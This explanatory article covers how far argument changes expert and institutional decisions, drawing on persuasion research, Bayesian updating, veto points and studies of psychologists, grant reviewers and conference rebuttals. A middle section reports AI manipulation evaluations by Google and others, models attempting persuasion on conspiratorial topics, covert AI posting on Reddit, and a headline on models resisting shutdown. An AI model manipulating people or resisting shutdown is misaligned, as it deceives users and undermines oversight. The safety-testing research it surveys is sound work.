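# How far argument and persuasion can change expert and institutional decisions

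## What has to happen for an argument to change a decision?

Persuasion means changing what someone believes, prefers or does by communicating with them. Much of the research on it is about the general public, such as voters, shoppers and patients. A narrower question is how far evidence and argument can change specialists' minds, and how far that then changes what courts, ministries, agencies and professional bodies do. The persuader may be a scientist, a lobbyist, a campaign group or an AI system, and the listener is the person they are trying to persuade.

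An expert here is someone whose training or long practice has given them detailed knowledge of the question, such as a cardiologist on heart drugs. An institutional decision is a choice that an organisation makes through its rules and offices, such as a law, a ruling, a budget or a clinical guideline. An institution's decisions can easily differ from what its experts believe. For example, a health ministry can employ a hundred specialists who all favour a screening programme and still not run one, because the finance ministry will not pay for it.

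### Persuasion and manipulation

Argument is only one way to change a mind. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, makes a common distinction between persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation, which deceives them instead. Researchers who measure persuasion often use the word more broadly, for any change that a message produces. In that usage, persuasion includes both "rational persuasion", which works by giving reasons, and manipulation, which works by deceiving people or bypassing their reasoning.

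Philosophers have not drawn a sharp line between manipulation and other kinds of influence. In an invented example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Irving fails to talk Tonya out of a plan by giving reasons, so he exaggerates the drawbacks, makes her feel guilty, nags her, or gets her to doubt her own judgement. All of these could reasonably count as manipulation, yet it is hard to say what they share. One family of theories holds that manipulation bypasses reason, often because the influence is hidden. But nagging is not hidden, and a graphic warning about smoking works on the emotions without being obviously manipulative. A second family treats manipulation as trickery, which fits Iago's treatment of Othello but not nagging. A third treats it as pressure that stops short of coercion, which covers nagging, but most of its defenders offer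 it only as an account of some cases. Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure covers more cases but leaves open why one word should apply to both. *An Elusive Concept* (2025), a book chapter on these attempts, raises the suspicion that no definition will work.

An argument can mislead experts even when every statement in it is true. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if the surgeon gives a 90% survival rate than if the surgeon gives a 10% fatality rate, though the two figures carry the same information. A lobbyist's brief can also mislead an official by leaving facts out. So a change in belief does not by itself show whether the listener weighed good reasons or was misled by a slanted choice of facts. One partial check is to tell the listener how the message worked and what it omitted, and then see whether she still holds the new belief.

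### The chain from argument to decision

In the 1940s, psychologists at Yale University began to break persuasion into stages. The Communication Initiative's *Information-Processing Paradigm* gives the original three as attention, comprehension and acceptance. William McGuire, a social psychologist at Yale, later expanded the list to twelve. A person has to be exposed to a message, attend to it, take an interest, understand it, learn any skills it teaches, and yield to it, which is McGuire's term for the change of attitude. The person then has to store the new view in memory, retrieve it when needed, decide based on it, act, find the action rewarding, and make the new position a habit. Each step depends on every earlier one. The memory steps matter a good deal for officials, who may hear an argument in January and vote in June.

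McGuire meant this sequence as a practical tool as well as a theory. A version of it in *Developing Effective Persuasion Campaigns* (McGuire, 1999) serves as a guide for constructing campaign messages. The sequence ends with one person's habits, but a decision inside an organisation needs more. The convinced official has to want to act on her belief, when acting may mean admitting an old mistake or annoying the minister who will decide on her promotion, and then other people have to agree.

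With these changes, the chain has six steps. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a research institute writes 1,000 briefs, each for a different official with a different decision to make, and six in ten of the briefs that reach each step get past it.

| Step | Briefs still in play, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| The argument reaches the official | 600 |
| She pays attention to it | 360 |
| She understands it | 216 |
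| She believes it | 130 |
| Her belief outweighs her incentives | 78 |
| The proposal survives the organisation's veto points | 47 |

Fewer than 5% of the briefs change a decision (0.6⁶ is about 0.047), even though no single step looks like much of an obstacle. The planners of VERB, an American campaign to get children to exercise, drew the same lesson from McGuire. *The VERB™ Campaign Logic Model* notes that a campaign loses a percentage of its audience at each stage, so it needs very high exposure to produce a measurable effect on a population.

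A campaign can do worse than its weakest step, because the losses compound. In the example, each step succeeds 60% of the time, but only 5% of briefs get through all of them. The Communication Initiative's comparison of a campaign to a chain that cannot be stronger than its weakest link is therefore true but too generous. It is still right about where to look for improvement, which is the weakest step. If five steps stand at 60% and belief stands at 10%, about 8 briefs in 1,000 succeed. Doubling belief to 20% doubles that number, while lifting attention from 60% to 90% raises it by only half. Small gains at every step compound too. At 80% per step, 262 briefs in 1,000 get through instead of 47.

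Such a calculation is only a rough guide, for three reasons. First, each rate covers only the cases that passed the earlier steps, and officials who read a brief may be more inclined than average to believe it. Second, persuaders can try again, and they lose little by failing at the first step. Third, an organisation's decision can depend on which people are persuaded as well as how many. Persuading one committee chair may be enough, but a member with the power to block a proposal may stop it even when nine in ten members support it.

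### Veto points

*Veto Players* (Tsebelis 2002) covers the last step in a general account of political systems. It builds on the idea of a veto point, a person or body whose refusal is enough to stop an institutional decision. A policy can change only if a certain number of actors agree. Some of them owe their position to a constitution, like the president, House and Senate in the United States, and others to politics, like the parties in a Western European coalition government. The "winset" of the status quo is Tsebelis's term for the set of outcomes that all of these actors would accept in place of the present policy. When the winset is small, no large change is possible, however good the case for one.

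The winset shrinks as veto players become more numerous, further apart in their views, and more internally cohesive. Tsebelis groups Italy with the United States because both have many veto players and therefore stable policy, although Italy is parliamentary and the United States is presidential. Britain and Greece each have a single veto player, so their policies can change sharply, though a government that is free to act may still choose to leave things alone.

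The chance of change depends on how far apart the veto holders' views are, as well as on how many veto holders there are. If three bodies must each approve a proposal and each has an independent 60% chance of doing so, the chance that all three agree is 22%. If they think so much alike that they always vote the same way, it is still 60%. A persuader therefore gains most from finding out who holds a veto and how far apart their views are. It also helps to know who sets the agenda. Someone who can make a take-it-or-leave-it proposal can choose the version she likes best among those the others would accept, so persuading her can settle the content of a reform. She has less of this power when the range of proposals everyone would accept is narrower, and none when no change is possible.

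Policy that resists argument is not necessarily bad, because the veto points that stop a well-founded reform also stop a foolish one with a clever advocate. Tsebelis takes no position on whether policy should be easy to change, since people who dislike the status quo will want institutions that can change it quickly and people who like it will want institutions that can't.

### How much should a listener move?

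The fourth step is belief, and judging it requires knowing how far the argument should have changed a listener's mind. Without that standard, scoring a persuader by how far listeners move, or a listener by how open-minded she seems, isn't very informative.

Updating is the revision of a belief in the light of new evidence. The belief before is the prior and the belief after is the posterior. Bayes' rule, which goes back to the eighteenth-century British clergyman Thomas Bayes, fixes the size of the step from one to the other. It is simplest in odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a horse with odds of 7 to 5 on winning has a 7 in 12 chance. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) calls the odds ratio rule:

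posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing this evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means the evidence is equally likely either way, so it gives no reason to believe or doubt the claim.

A doctor who thinks a new drug is as likely to work as not has odds of 1 to 1. She reads a trial whose result is four times as probable if the drug works as if it does not. Her odds become 4 to 1, or 80%, a rise of 30 percentage points. Her colleague has spent years on this class of drugs and has watched nearly all of them fail, so he starts at 1 to 19, or 5%. The same trial takes him to 4 to 19, about 17%, a rise of 12 points. A third doctor who starts at 1% ends just under 4%. All three reasoned correctly, because each multiplied their odds by four.

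Part of the difference comes from the percentage scale, which compresses differences between beliefs near 0 and 100. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* uses the logarithm of the odds instead, so each piece of evidence with a ratio of 2 to 1 moves a listener by the same amount, wherever they began. The trial moves each doctor two of these steps. But researchers mostly report attitude change in percentage points, which makes people with firm views look harder to move than they are.

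An expert whose estimate is far from 0% or 100% can also have good reason to barely change it. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an urn of 10,000 red and black balls from which someone has made 1,000 random draws, returning the ball each time, and seen 750 red and 250 black. She reasonably puts the chance of red on the next draw at 75%. Suppose a novice who has seen three reds in four draws also says 75%, and then both see ten more draws, all black. If they go by the share of red they have seen, the novice drops to 21% and the first person to 74%. Her thousand draws had already nearly ruled out a mostly black urn, and ten more were too few to change that. Statisticians often express this as a weighted average of the old estimate and the new evidence, in which the old estimate gets more weight when more evidence lies behind it.

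How much a piece of evidence should change someone's view also depends on what they already know. If a specialist read a trial last year and took it into account then, she learns nothing new when an advocate sends it to her, so the likelihood ratio of the repeat is 1. When she doesn't change her mind, the advocate may wrongly conclude that she is closed-minded.

How far an argument should move a listener also depends on who is making it. Suppose a company would produce an impressive safety report 90% of the time if its product were safe and 75% of the time if it were not. The report has a likelihood ratio of 1.2, so it should raise an undecided regulator's confidence that the product is safe from 50% to about 55%. A persuader who can make a good case for anything gives a wary listener little reason to believe any particular case, which is one source of theorists' formal limits on persuasion.

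Bayes' rule describes an idealised listener who already sees everything that follows from her beliefs, so an argument containing no new facts could not change her mind. Real experts overlook implications, and pointing one out can rightly change their minds. How much it should do so is harder to calculate than the effect that a drug trial's results should have.

A small change in belief can reflect stubbornness or good judgement. If the doctor who started at 5% goes to 17% after reading the trial, he has followed the rule. If he stays at 5% he is stubborn, and if he jumps to 60% he is gullible. To tell these apart, an observer needs the doctor's prior and a defensible figure for the strength of the evidence, preferably written down before the doctor sees the result. Watching him over many questions also helps, because a well-informed listener moves a little in both directions as evidence comes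 in and ends up right more often than not, while a stubborn one doesn't move or moves only towards what he would like to be true.

### Ability, readiness and freedom to act

The chain mixes together three quantities that need separate measurement.

A persuader's ability is how far they can move a given listener with a given amount of access. It mainly affects whether the listener understands and believes the argument. Getting access depends on money, reputation and contacts as well as skill. Simon, writing about AI systems, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part, and thinks getting someone's attention is harder and changing a view they already hold is harder still.

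A listener's readiness to move is how far she changes her mind in response to an argument of a given strength. It depends on her prior beliefs, her knowledge and her trust in the source, as well as her vanity and her loyalty to her side. High readiness isn't good in itself, since a gullible doctor has it too.

An institution's freedom to act is the range of decisions that its rules, budget and veto points leave open, given what its members believe. Some incentives, such as an official's pride, come from the listener, and others, such as a threat to her promotion, come from the institution that employs her.

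Because the steps multiply, each of these quantities limits what the others can achieve. In the example of the 1,000 briefs, a persuader whom every attentive official understood and believed would raise the number of changed decisions from 47 to 130. The same persuader would change no decisions at an institution that legally could not act. To measure one of the three quantities, researchers have to hold the other two constant. They can measure ability by sending different persuaders to similar listeners, and readiness by giving the same message to different kinds of listener. Freedom to act is the hardest to isolate because it requires institutions whose members believe the same things but whose rules differ.

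## How is persuasive ability measured, and how much do human persuaders differ?

Persuasive ability has no natural unit. Researchers have measured it by how far attitudes move, how many people act, where a persuader ranks among human writers, who wins a debate, how much money listeners give, and how much of the effect remains months later. These measures can rank persuaders differently, so a claim that one persuader is better than another means little unless the reader knows which measure it is based on.

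### Changes in attitude

In the most common test, listeners rate their agreement with a claim from 0 to 100 before and after the persuader talks to them. A control group also rates the claim twice, but doesn't hear the argument. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, had an AI system argue with volunteers about claims such as "Social media are making people stupid". Volunteers in the control group rated a claim of this kind before and after a chat about something else, such as whether dogs are better than cats. If the people who hear the argument move 12 points and the control group moves 4, the persuader's measured effect is 8 points.

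The control group matters in this experiment because the AI system always argued against the side that the volunteer had first taken. Someone who gave an unusually low first answer on a whim would tend to give a higher second answer even without hearing an argument. Without a control group, that change would be mistaken for persuasion.

Moore and colleagues also asked for a rating after each of the persuader's messages. About half of the volunteers barely changed their ratings. The others changed theirs roughly eleven times as much, mostly early in the conversation, and then drifted part of the way back. The average change therefore describes few of the volunteers, and a rating taken halfway through would have overstated the final effect. The ratings also measure only what people report. Some people will change their answer to please the experimenter, and others will change their minds but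 never act on it.

### The persuasion rate

Economists prefer to count what people do. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, a survey of field studies on shoppers, voters, donors and investors, put most of their results in terms of the persuasion rate. Of the people whom a message reaches and who would not have acted without it, this is the percentage who act because of it. For a yes-or-no action the formula is:

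f = 100 × (yT − yC) / (eT − eC) × 1 / (1 − y0)

Here yT and yC are the shares of the treatment and control groups who act, eT and eC are the shares of each group that the message reaches, and y0 is the share who would act without the message. Researchers often cannot observe y0, so they use yC instead.

In an experiment before a 1998 election in New Haven, Connecticut, for example, the political scientists Alan Gerber and Donald Green sent canvassers to some voters' homes to urge them to vote. Turnout was 44.8% in the control group and 47.2% among the voters on the canvassers' list, a difference of 2.4 percentage points. But the canvassers reached only 27.9% of their list, so the effect on those they reached was about 8.6 points (2.4 divided by 0.279). Since 44.8% would have voted anyway, 55.2% were left to persuade. Dividing 8.6 by 0.552 gives a persuasion rate of 15.6%, which means the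 canvassers persuaded about one in six of the people they met who would otherwise not have voted.

The table lists some other rates that DellaVigna and Gentzkow calculated. When they did not know how many people a message had reached, they assumed it had reached everyone, so those rates are minimums.

| Message | Control group who acted | Treatment group who acted | Reached | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
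| Card reminding Chicago voters to register, 1924 | 33.0% | 42.0% | 100% | 13.4% |
| Canvassing at the door, New Haven | 44.8% | 47.2% | 27.9% | 15.6% |
| One to three cards by post, New Haven | 42.2% | 42.8% | 100% (assumed) | 1.0% |
| Extra clothing catalogues, occasional customers | 33.9% | 36.7% | 100% (assumed) | 4.3% |
| Extra clothing catalogues, frequent customers | 66.8% | 69.1% | 100% (assumed) | 7.0% |
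| Fundraising at the door, North Carolina | 0% (assumed) | 10.8% | 36.3% | 29.7% |

The choice of measure can change which catalogue customers look easier to persuade. Extra catalogues raised the share who bought something by 2.8 percentage points among occasional customers and by 2.3 points among frequent customers. But the persuasion rate is higher for frequent customers, because it adjusts for the share of customers left to win over, which was smaller in that group.

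Adjusting for reach can also reconcile studies that seem to conflict. The arrival of Fox News on local cable raised the Republican share of the 2000 presidential vote by about 0.4 points. In an experiment, free subscriptions to the *Washington Post* raised the Democratic share in a state election by 11.2 points, as reported in a survey of voters. Fox reached few additional viewers, while nearly everyone in the subscription group received the paper. The persuasion rates, calculated with a slightly different formula for vote shares, are 11.6% for Fox and 20% for the *Post*.

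The measure has faults of its own. It is a net figure, so a message that wins over ten people and puts off four scores the same as one that wins over six and puts off nobody. It also treats easy and hard requests alike, though getting someone to fill in a registration form is easier than getting them to change party. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (2023) shows formally that the usual formula generally does not give the true causal rate and often overstates it. One problem is that the formula divides the effect on the people reached by the share of the whole population who would not have acted anyway. Suppose only 30% of the New Haven residents who opened their doors would have voted anyway. Then 70% of them were open to persuasion instead of 55.2%, and the rate falls from 15.6% to about 12%. If they had been more likely to vote than average, the formula would understate the rate.

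### Rankings, debates, donations and lasting effects

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has ranked its models against human writers on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite strangers to argue them out of it. Contractors rated the arguments and put GPT-4o, a 2024 model, at about the 78th percentile, according to *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026). When other researchers covertly ran the same model on the live forum, it came out at about the 98th percentile. A percentile compares the model with human persuaders but doesn't show how far apart they are. If human writers barely differ, one at the 98th percentile may move readers hardly further than one at the 50th. OpenAI's contractors also judged only how persuasive a text looked, and nobody had to change their mind. The forum's users don't represent people in general either,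 since they chose to join and many came to be challenged.

A debate removes many of the differences that make persuaders hard to compare, because both sides address the same audience on the same question. The meaning of a win depends on the rules. Some contests poll the audience before and after, and the side that gained more votes wins. Others use trained judges, who reward rebuttal and structure regardless of their own beliefs, so a debater can win often without being unusually good at changing minds. Linch describes four 2026 laboratory experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. In one, elite debaters matched AI systems only after the debaters were coached in how to change attitudes and the AI systems' messages were limited in length. A win also doesn't show the margin, and a debater who faces weak opponents will win often.

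Donations are harder to fake than ratings because the listener has to give up money. But the amounts can be very small. In another of the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, professional canvassers sought gifts of fractions of a pound for Save the Children, and Linch doubts that the result carries over to larger gifts. A gift also doesn't show that the giver has changed her mind about the cause. DellaVigna, List and Malmendier sent fundraisers door to door for an out-of-state charity that locals consistently ranked last of five, and 10.9% of the households that opened the door still gave, some probably to end an awkward conversation. In a Swiss mailing that DellaVigna and Gentzkow also review, enclosing four postcards as a present raised the share of people who donated from 12.2% to 20.6%, although the letter made the same case for the charity either way.

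Most tests end within minutes of the argument. Follow-ups are rarer but more informative, because they can distinguish lasting change from momentary agreement. In a 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by 20%, and Linch notes that the reduction was still there two months later. Follow-ups also cost more, and some participants drop out, perhaps the ones who disliked the experience. If the effect has gone, a follow-up alone cannot show whether the listener forgot the argument or heard a better reply.

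### The audience and the setting

These scores depend on the audience as well as the persuader. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gave persuaders the same task with different audiences. OpenAI's model o3 and human volunteers each had to steer a listener towards one of three policy proposals by revealing facts about the proposals. They had to select which facts to reveal, because a listener who learned everything would choose a different proposal. The first listener was a computer program that responded only to facts bearing on the preferences the experimenters had given it. When o3 could see those preferences in advance, it excelled. When it had to discover them by asking, it did no better than chance, while the humans did moderately well either way. When the listeners were people, o3 out-persuaded the humans, most clearly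 when it could see in advance what the listener knew and wanted. A test that used only the program and hid its preferences would therefore have ranked the humans above o3.

The measured effect of persuasion also depends on what the audience already knows. Television advertisements for a new yoghurt had about the same effect as a 10-cent price cut on households that had never bought it, and about a fifth of that effect on households that had. Stock analysts whose banks do business with a company are more inclined than other analysts to recommend its shares. Malmendier and Shanthikumar, in another study that DellaVigna and Gentzkow review, found that large, professional traders ignored those recommendations, while small, amateur traders followed them.

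Coppock (2019), by contrast, argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* that everyone responds to persuasive information by updating in the same direction and by about the same amount. If so, it would matter much less whom a researcher recruits. This may be compatible with the findings on traders and yoghurt buyers. People on opposite sides of a political question can respond alike to a new fact if it is equally new to both. But large traders treated a source with a conflict of interest differently from small traders, and experienced yoghurt buyers already knew how the yoghurt tasted. Experts usually differ from the public both in how they treat such sources and in what they already know, so a persuader's score with the public is a poor guide to their score with experts.

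Some researchers save money by having an AI system play the listener. In a study of how beliefs change during a conversation, Moore and colleagues found that an ordinary language model playing the listener shifted too far toward a naive persuader's position. A simulated listener with an explicit network of linked beliefs moved slightly away from the same persuader's position. Changing the simulated listener also changed which AI persuaders ranked highest, so rankings from simulated conversations may depend more on the choice of listener than on the persuaders' ability.

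### How AI developers test for manipulation

AI developers have reason to measure persuasion because they must decide whether a model is safe to release. In September 2025, Google added "harmful manipulation" to the risks it tracks, as Axios reported in *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out the company's rules for handling dangerous abilities in its models. Under these rules, a model crosses the threshold for harmful manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts and severe harm could reasonably result. Google calls the threshold exploratory and puts no number on "substantially". Its testers run early-warning evaluations, which are meant to trigger an alert before a model reaches the threshold.

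Google DeepMind (2026) tests a model's persuasive ability by comparing three groups of people. One group gets information without an AI system, another talks to a model that has a persuasive goal, and the third talks to a model explicitly instructed to manipulate. The testers record participants' attitudes before and after, and then their behavior. This design shows how much the model adds to ordinary information, but not whether it is better than a good salesman, because no group talks to a skilled human persuader. How often a model used manipulative tactics did not reliably predict how well they worked, and results differed between countries.

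Google used these evaluations on its Gemini 3 Pro model, and the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists harmful manipulation as one of four risk domains. By October 2026 the subject took up about fifteen pages of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), including a section on testing by outsiders. Google's summary, quoted by the commentator Zvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, lists cyberattacks, biological weapons and stealth, but not manipulation, as areas where the model may be approaching thresholds.

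OpenAI, by contrast, decided in April 2025 to stop checking models for persuasion and manipulation before release and to watch for misuse afterwards, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*. None of the seven main safety points at the start of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) concerns persuasion. Monitoring can catch what people really do with a model, but it has no control group and will tend to miss the most skilful manipulation, because the targets don't know they were manipulated.

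In *It's the Thought that Counts*, outside researchers Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) tested whether models will try to persuade people on harmful topics. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* recounts that in August 2025 four models, including GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus, attempted persuasion almost every time on controversial and conspiratorial subjects and less often on plainly harmful ones. These rates don't measure persuasive ability, because a model may try every time and convince nobody, or refuse despite being very persuasive.

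### Does it matter which lawyer a defendant gets?

Human persuaders are hard to compare because good ones choose their audiences. A famous barrister wins more often than a beginner partly because clients with strong cases can afford her. Courts sometimes remove this problem by assigning defence lawyers effectively at random.

In *The Luck of the Draw* (2007), David Abrams and Albert Yoon studied felony cases from Las Vegas, where the public defender's office assigned cases to its lawyers at random. They found substantial differences between lawyers that the mix of cases could not explain. Clients of a lawyer with ten years in the office served sentences 17% shorter, on average, than clients of a lawyer in her first year, a difference of about six months on a three-year sentence. A lawyer's law school made no detectable difference.

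In *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, James Anderson and Paul Heaton (2012) found larger effects in Philadelphia. The public defender's office there represented one in five poor defendants charged with murder, and court-appointed private lawyers represented the rest. Compared with the appointed lawyers, the public defenders cut the conviction rate by 19%, the chance of a life sentence by 62%, and the expected time in prison by 24%.

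These differences are large, but they reflect much more than argument. A defence lawyer tracks down witnesses, hires experts, judges plea offers and persuades clients to accept good ones. The Philadelphia study also compares two ways of organising the work. The appointed lawyers worked largely alone, for low fees that gave them little reason to prepare, while the defenders had colleagues and investigators to help them. Both studies therefore give a rough upper limit on what better advocacy could have achieved for these defendants. The gap would presumably be smaller if a judge or jury heard the same evidence from two lawyers of different skill.

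### Small differences between messages

Differences are much smaller in experiments that vary only the message. In *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (2021), Daniel O'Keefe and Hans Hoeken reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices, such as whether to tell a story, whether to stress gains or losses, and whether to mention the other side's case. The typical average difference between the two options was a correlation of about 0.10. With a difference that size, a random person who got the better version would be more persuaded than a random person who got the worse one about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. For most of the choices, the range of results to expect in a new case included the option that was better on average doing worse than the alternative.

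Professionals do not seem to know which messages work, either. David Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *Political Practitioners Poorly Predict Which Messages Persuade the Public*, tested 172 messages on 21 political issues and asked political practitioners to predict the results. They did barely better than chance, and not meaningfully better than members of the public.

Political campaigns provide the largest body of evidence. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck (2020) tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 American presidential race in 59 experiments on 34,000 people. The average advertisement moved a candidate's rating by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale and voting intentions by less than one percentage point. The effects varied little with who had paid for the advertisement, whether it attacked or praised a candidate, or which party the viewer supported. Joshua Kalla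 and David Broockman (2018) combined 40 earlier field experiments on campaign contact with nine of their own. Their best estimate of the effect of contact and advertising on whom people vote for in a general election was zero. They did find effects when a campaign made an unusual effort to identify persuadable voters and the opponent held an unusually unpopular position. Contact long before election day also had an effect, but it faded.

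That zero contrasts with the result in New Haven, where canvassers got about one in six of the non-voters they met to turn out. The results differ because the requests were different. Someone who already thinks voting is a duty may need only a reminder, while someone choosing between two parties has years of reasons behind the choice. The same canvasser talking to the same people can therefore seem gifted or useless, depending on whether she asks them to vote or to support a particular party.

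Some messages are still more persuasive than others. In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Luke Hewitt and colleagues (2024) obtained the complete archive of a company that tests campaign advertisements, which covered 617 advertisements, 146 experiments and more than 500,000 respondents. The best advertisements were only slightly more persuasive than average, but the difference was enough to matter to a campaign trying to reach millions of voters. Common theories of what makes an advertisement persuasive were of limited use in predicting which would do best, and patterns found in one election often did not hold in another.

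### A low ceiling or too little feedback?

One reading of these results is that even the best persuaders can change people's views only a little. People already have views on most things anyone wants to persuade them of, and they have heard most of the arguments. A competent persuader would then achieve nearly all the change that is possible, so extra talent would add little.

The other reading is that humans are poor persuaders because they rarely find out what works. Campaign writers and canvassers never see which votes they changed. Even perfect records would not help much. If two scripts each succeed about half the time and one is better by one percentage point, telling them apart with the usual statistical reliability takes about 39,000 conversations with each. A canvasser who held 30 conversations a day, 250 days a year, would need more than ten years to learn which script is better.

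The same arithmetic also limits how much the feedback argument can explain. A difference of ten points would show up after about 400 conversations with each script, or five or six weeks of work. Fundraisers and salespeople see at once whether they have succeeded, and they have had generations to find a ten-point improvement. If a simple change of wording could produce large gains, somebody would probably have found it and everyone else would have copied it. Lack of feedback better explains why nobody has found the small gains. Twenty of those could add up to a large one if they still worked in combination, but the findings of Hewitt and of O'Keefe and Hoeken make that less likely, because an advantage in one setting often disappears in the next.

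The Las Vegas lawyers fit the feedback explanation somewhat better, because they learn the outcome of every case and the experienced ones get better results. But experience may have improved their judgement of plea offers more than their arguments, and comparing veterans with beginners cannot by itself rule out that weaker lawyers leave the office early.

Both readings have to allow for the narrow range of messages compared. Professionals or researchers who were trying to write a decent message produced nearly all of them, so small differences among these messages are compatible with a large gap between competent and hopeless ones. The experiments also fixed most of what a skilled persuader would want to choose, such as whom to approach, when, and how long to stay, and an advertisement cannot ask viewers about their concerns and respond to them.

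Persuasion probably has a low ceiling when it consists of a single advertisement, leaflet or short visit about a familiar question. The campaign studies offer little evidence either way about longer exchanges that respond to the listener. The best evidence that persuasion in such exchanges can exceed the human level comes from experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, described by Linch, in which AI systems out-persuaded both expert debaters and professional canvassers in single conversations.

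## How far do scientists, doctors and judges move when shown evidence or argument?

New evidence or argument in an expert's own field can lead her to revise an estimate (such as the probability that a finding is real), change a practice (such as which drug she prescribes), or abandon a position she has defended in print for years. Experts often revise estimates, though usually by less than the evidence seems to warrant. They change their practices less. They probably seldom abandon a position, but nobody has measured this well.

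### Psychologists and replication results

During the 2010s, teams of laboratories repeated well-known psychology experiments with large samples and got the original result only about half the time. These replications are a good test of how specialists respond to evidence, because the evidence was new and its strength was easy to measure. *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence* (McDiarmid, 2021) used them to study 1,096 psychologists, from graduate students to professors.

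Each psychologist read short summaries of three published findings. For each finding, she estimated the size of the effect and the probability that it was more than trivial (a difference between groups of more than 0.1 standard deviations). A year or more later, she read the replication results and answered again, without a reminder of her earlier answers.

McDiarmid also calculated what each psychologist should have believed after seeing the replication. The psychologist's first two answers define a bell curve for her prior, and the replication's result and standard error define another. Bayes' rule combines the curves and gives more weight to the narrower one. Suppose a psychologist guesses that the effect is 0.25 and is 85% sure that it is more than trivial. If a replication then finds an effect of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.05, her confidence should fall to 27%.

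| Replication result | Average probability before | Average probability after | After, by Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called for less confidence | 63% | 28% | 5% |
| Called for more confidence | 68% | 80% | 97% |

The psychologists moved in the right direction both times. They moved about 60% of the distance when the evidence went against the finding and about 40% when it supported it. A short summary of the unfavorable evidence was enough to move the average psychologist from thinking that an effect was probably real to thinking that it probably wasn't.

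Whether they moved too little depends on how far they should have trusted the replications, because the calculation takes each one at face value. A psychologist who suspects that the second team changed something important is right to move less. McDiarmid therefore looked separately at cases where psychologists gave the replication top marks for quality and saw only minor differences from the original. They still stopped at 17% where Bayes' rule gave 4%, and at 83% where it gave 98%. Distrust of particular replications therefore probably explains part of the gap, but not all of it. Some of the rest may also be sensible, since people who have just seen half of a field's prominent findings fail have reason to avoid near-certainty.

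Pride does not seem to be the main cause. Some of the psychologists had predicted how they would respond to various possible results, and they moved slightly further than they had predicted. UC Merced's *Smaldino Studies Change in Psychologists’ Beliefs in New Study* (2021), an account of the journal version by McDiarmid and colleagues, also reports that psychologists predicted their own reactions well. Those who most wanted a finding to hold up lowered their confidence more than others did, apparently because they had started out more confident. Among psychologists who started out equally confident, those with more invested moved slightly less. Those who considered themselves experts on confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, updated no better than the rest.

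Nearly all of these psychologists were presumably judging other people's experiments, however, and a change of mind cost them nothing.

### Reviewers who see other reviewers' scores

Experts also change their judgments when they learn what other experts think, even without hearing why. Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues ran an experiment inside a real competition for small research grants, reported in *Social Influence among Experts*, a later version of a 2019 working paper. They recruited 277 faculty members from seven American medical schools to score 47 proposals from 1 to 8. They then showed most reviewers an invented range of scores, such as 2 to 5, that supposedly came from other reviewers and lay entirely above or below the reviewer's own score. They based the awards on the reviewers' original scores.

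Reviewers changed their score in 47% of these reviews. In the 30 control reviews, where they saw only their own score again, nobody changed their score. Nearly nine in ten changes were by one point, and all but one were towards the invented scores. It made no difference whether the other reviewers supposedly worked in the same discipline. Women changed their scores about 13 percentage points more often than men, and the most cited tenth of reviewers changed theirs about 24 percentage points less often than the rest.

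Reviewers who cared only about accuracy would arguably have changed their scores more often. Reviewers of grant proposals agree with one another only slightly more than they would by chance, so several colleagues' opinions should count for at least as much as one's own. Some of the reviewers who didn't change their scores may have wanted to move by less than half a point, which the scale did not allow. But those who did move were responding to uninformative numbers, which means that anyone who can fake a consensus among experts can shift experts' judgments without offering an argument.

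Reviewers revised very high scores downwards 64% of the time but very low scores upwards only 24% of the time. In the middle of the scale, where the researchers could randomise the direction, higher and lower scores had about the same effect. A reviewer who gives a proposal the bottom mark may have found a specific flaw, which a colleague's good opinion does not remove. Teplitskiy and colleagues point out that this pattern favours safe proposals over bold ones that divide reviewers.

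### Authors who answer their reviewers

Computer science conferences provide far more data on argument between experts. Reviewers score each submitted paper, the authors write a rebuttal, and the reviewers may then change their scores. The authors know the paper better than anyone and have a strong incentive to argue well.

*Does My Rebuttal Matter?* (Gao, Eger and colleagues, 2019) studies the 2018 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) uses first scores from the 2024 and 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which the team saved before later scores overwrote them. *From peer review nuances to best practices* (Lu, 2026) gives figures for EMNLP 2025, another large conference on language processing. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer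 Review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) gives the figure for NeurIPS 2016, a machine learning conference.

| Conference | Scores changed | Raised | Lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2016 | 10% | not given | not given |
| ACL 2018 | 13% | 6% | 6% |
| ICLR 2024 | 19% | 17% | 1% |
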